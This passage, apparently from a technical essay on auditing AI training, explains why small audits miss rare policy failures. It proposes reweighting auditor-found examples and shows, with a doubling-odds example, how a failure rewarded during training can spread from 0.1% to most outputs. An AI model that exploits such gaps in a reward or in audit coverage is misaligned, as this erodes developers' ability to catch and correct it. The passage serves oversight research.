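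This test detects broad changes much better than rare failures. A new failure in 1% of outputs would move the average by at most one point, and it would take about 6,400 labels to make that difference twice the standard error. But if people describe each fault they find, a single example could lead to a new heading long before the average moves.

Rare failures also need extra weight in the new training data. A failure with a rate of 0.1% appears about ten times in 10,000 fresh outputs, which is too few to influence a reward model much. Developers could collect more examples by prompting the policy with situations similar to those where the failure occurred, or they could repeat the examples that auditors found. Class-specific thresholds have a similar effect for image classifiers.

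The interval between updates matters because a failure can become more common before the next one. Suppose a failure starts at 0.1% of outputs and each stage of training doubles its odds. It reaches 3.1% after five stages and 51% after ten. A random sample of 100 outputs would have only a 10% chance of including the failure at the start, but a 96% chance after five stages. The developer could then still correct the reward before the failure became the policy's usual behaviour. Frequent small audits during training can therefore catch a spreading failure that a single audit at the start would probably miss, although they are little help in catching one that stays rare.
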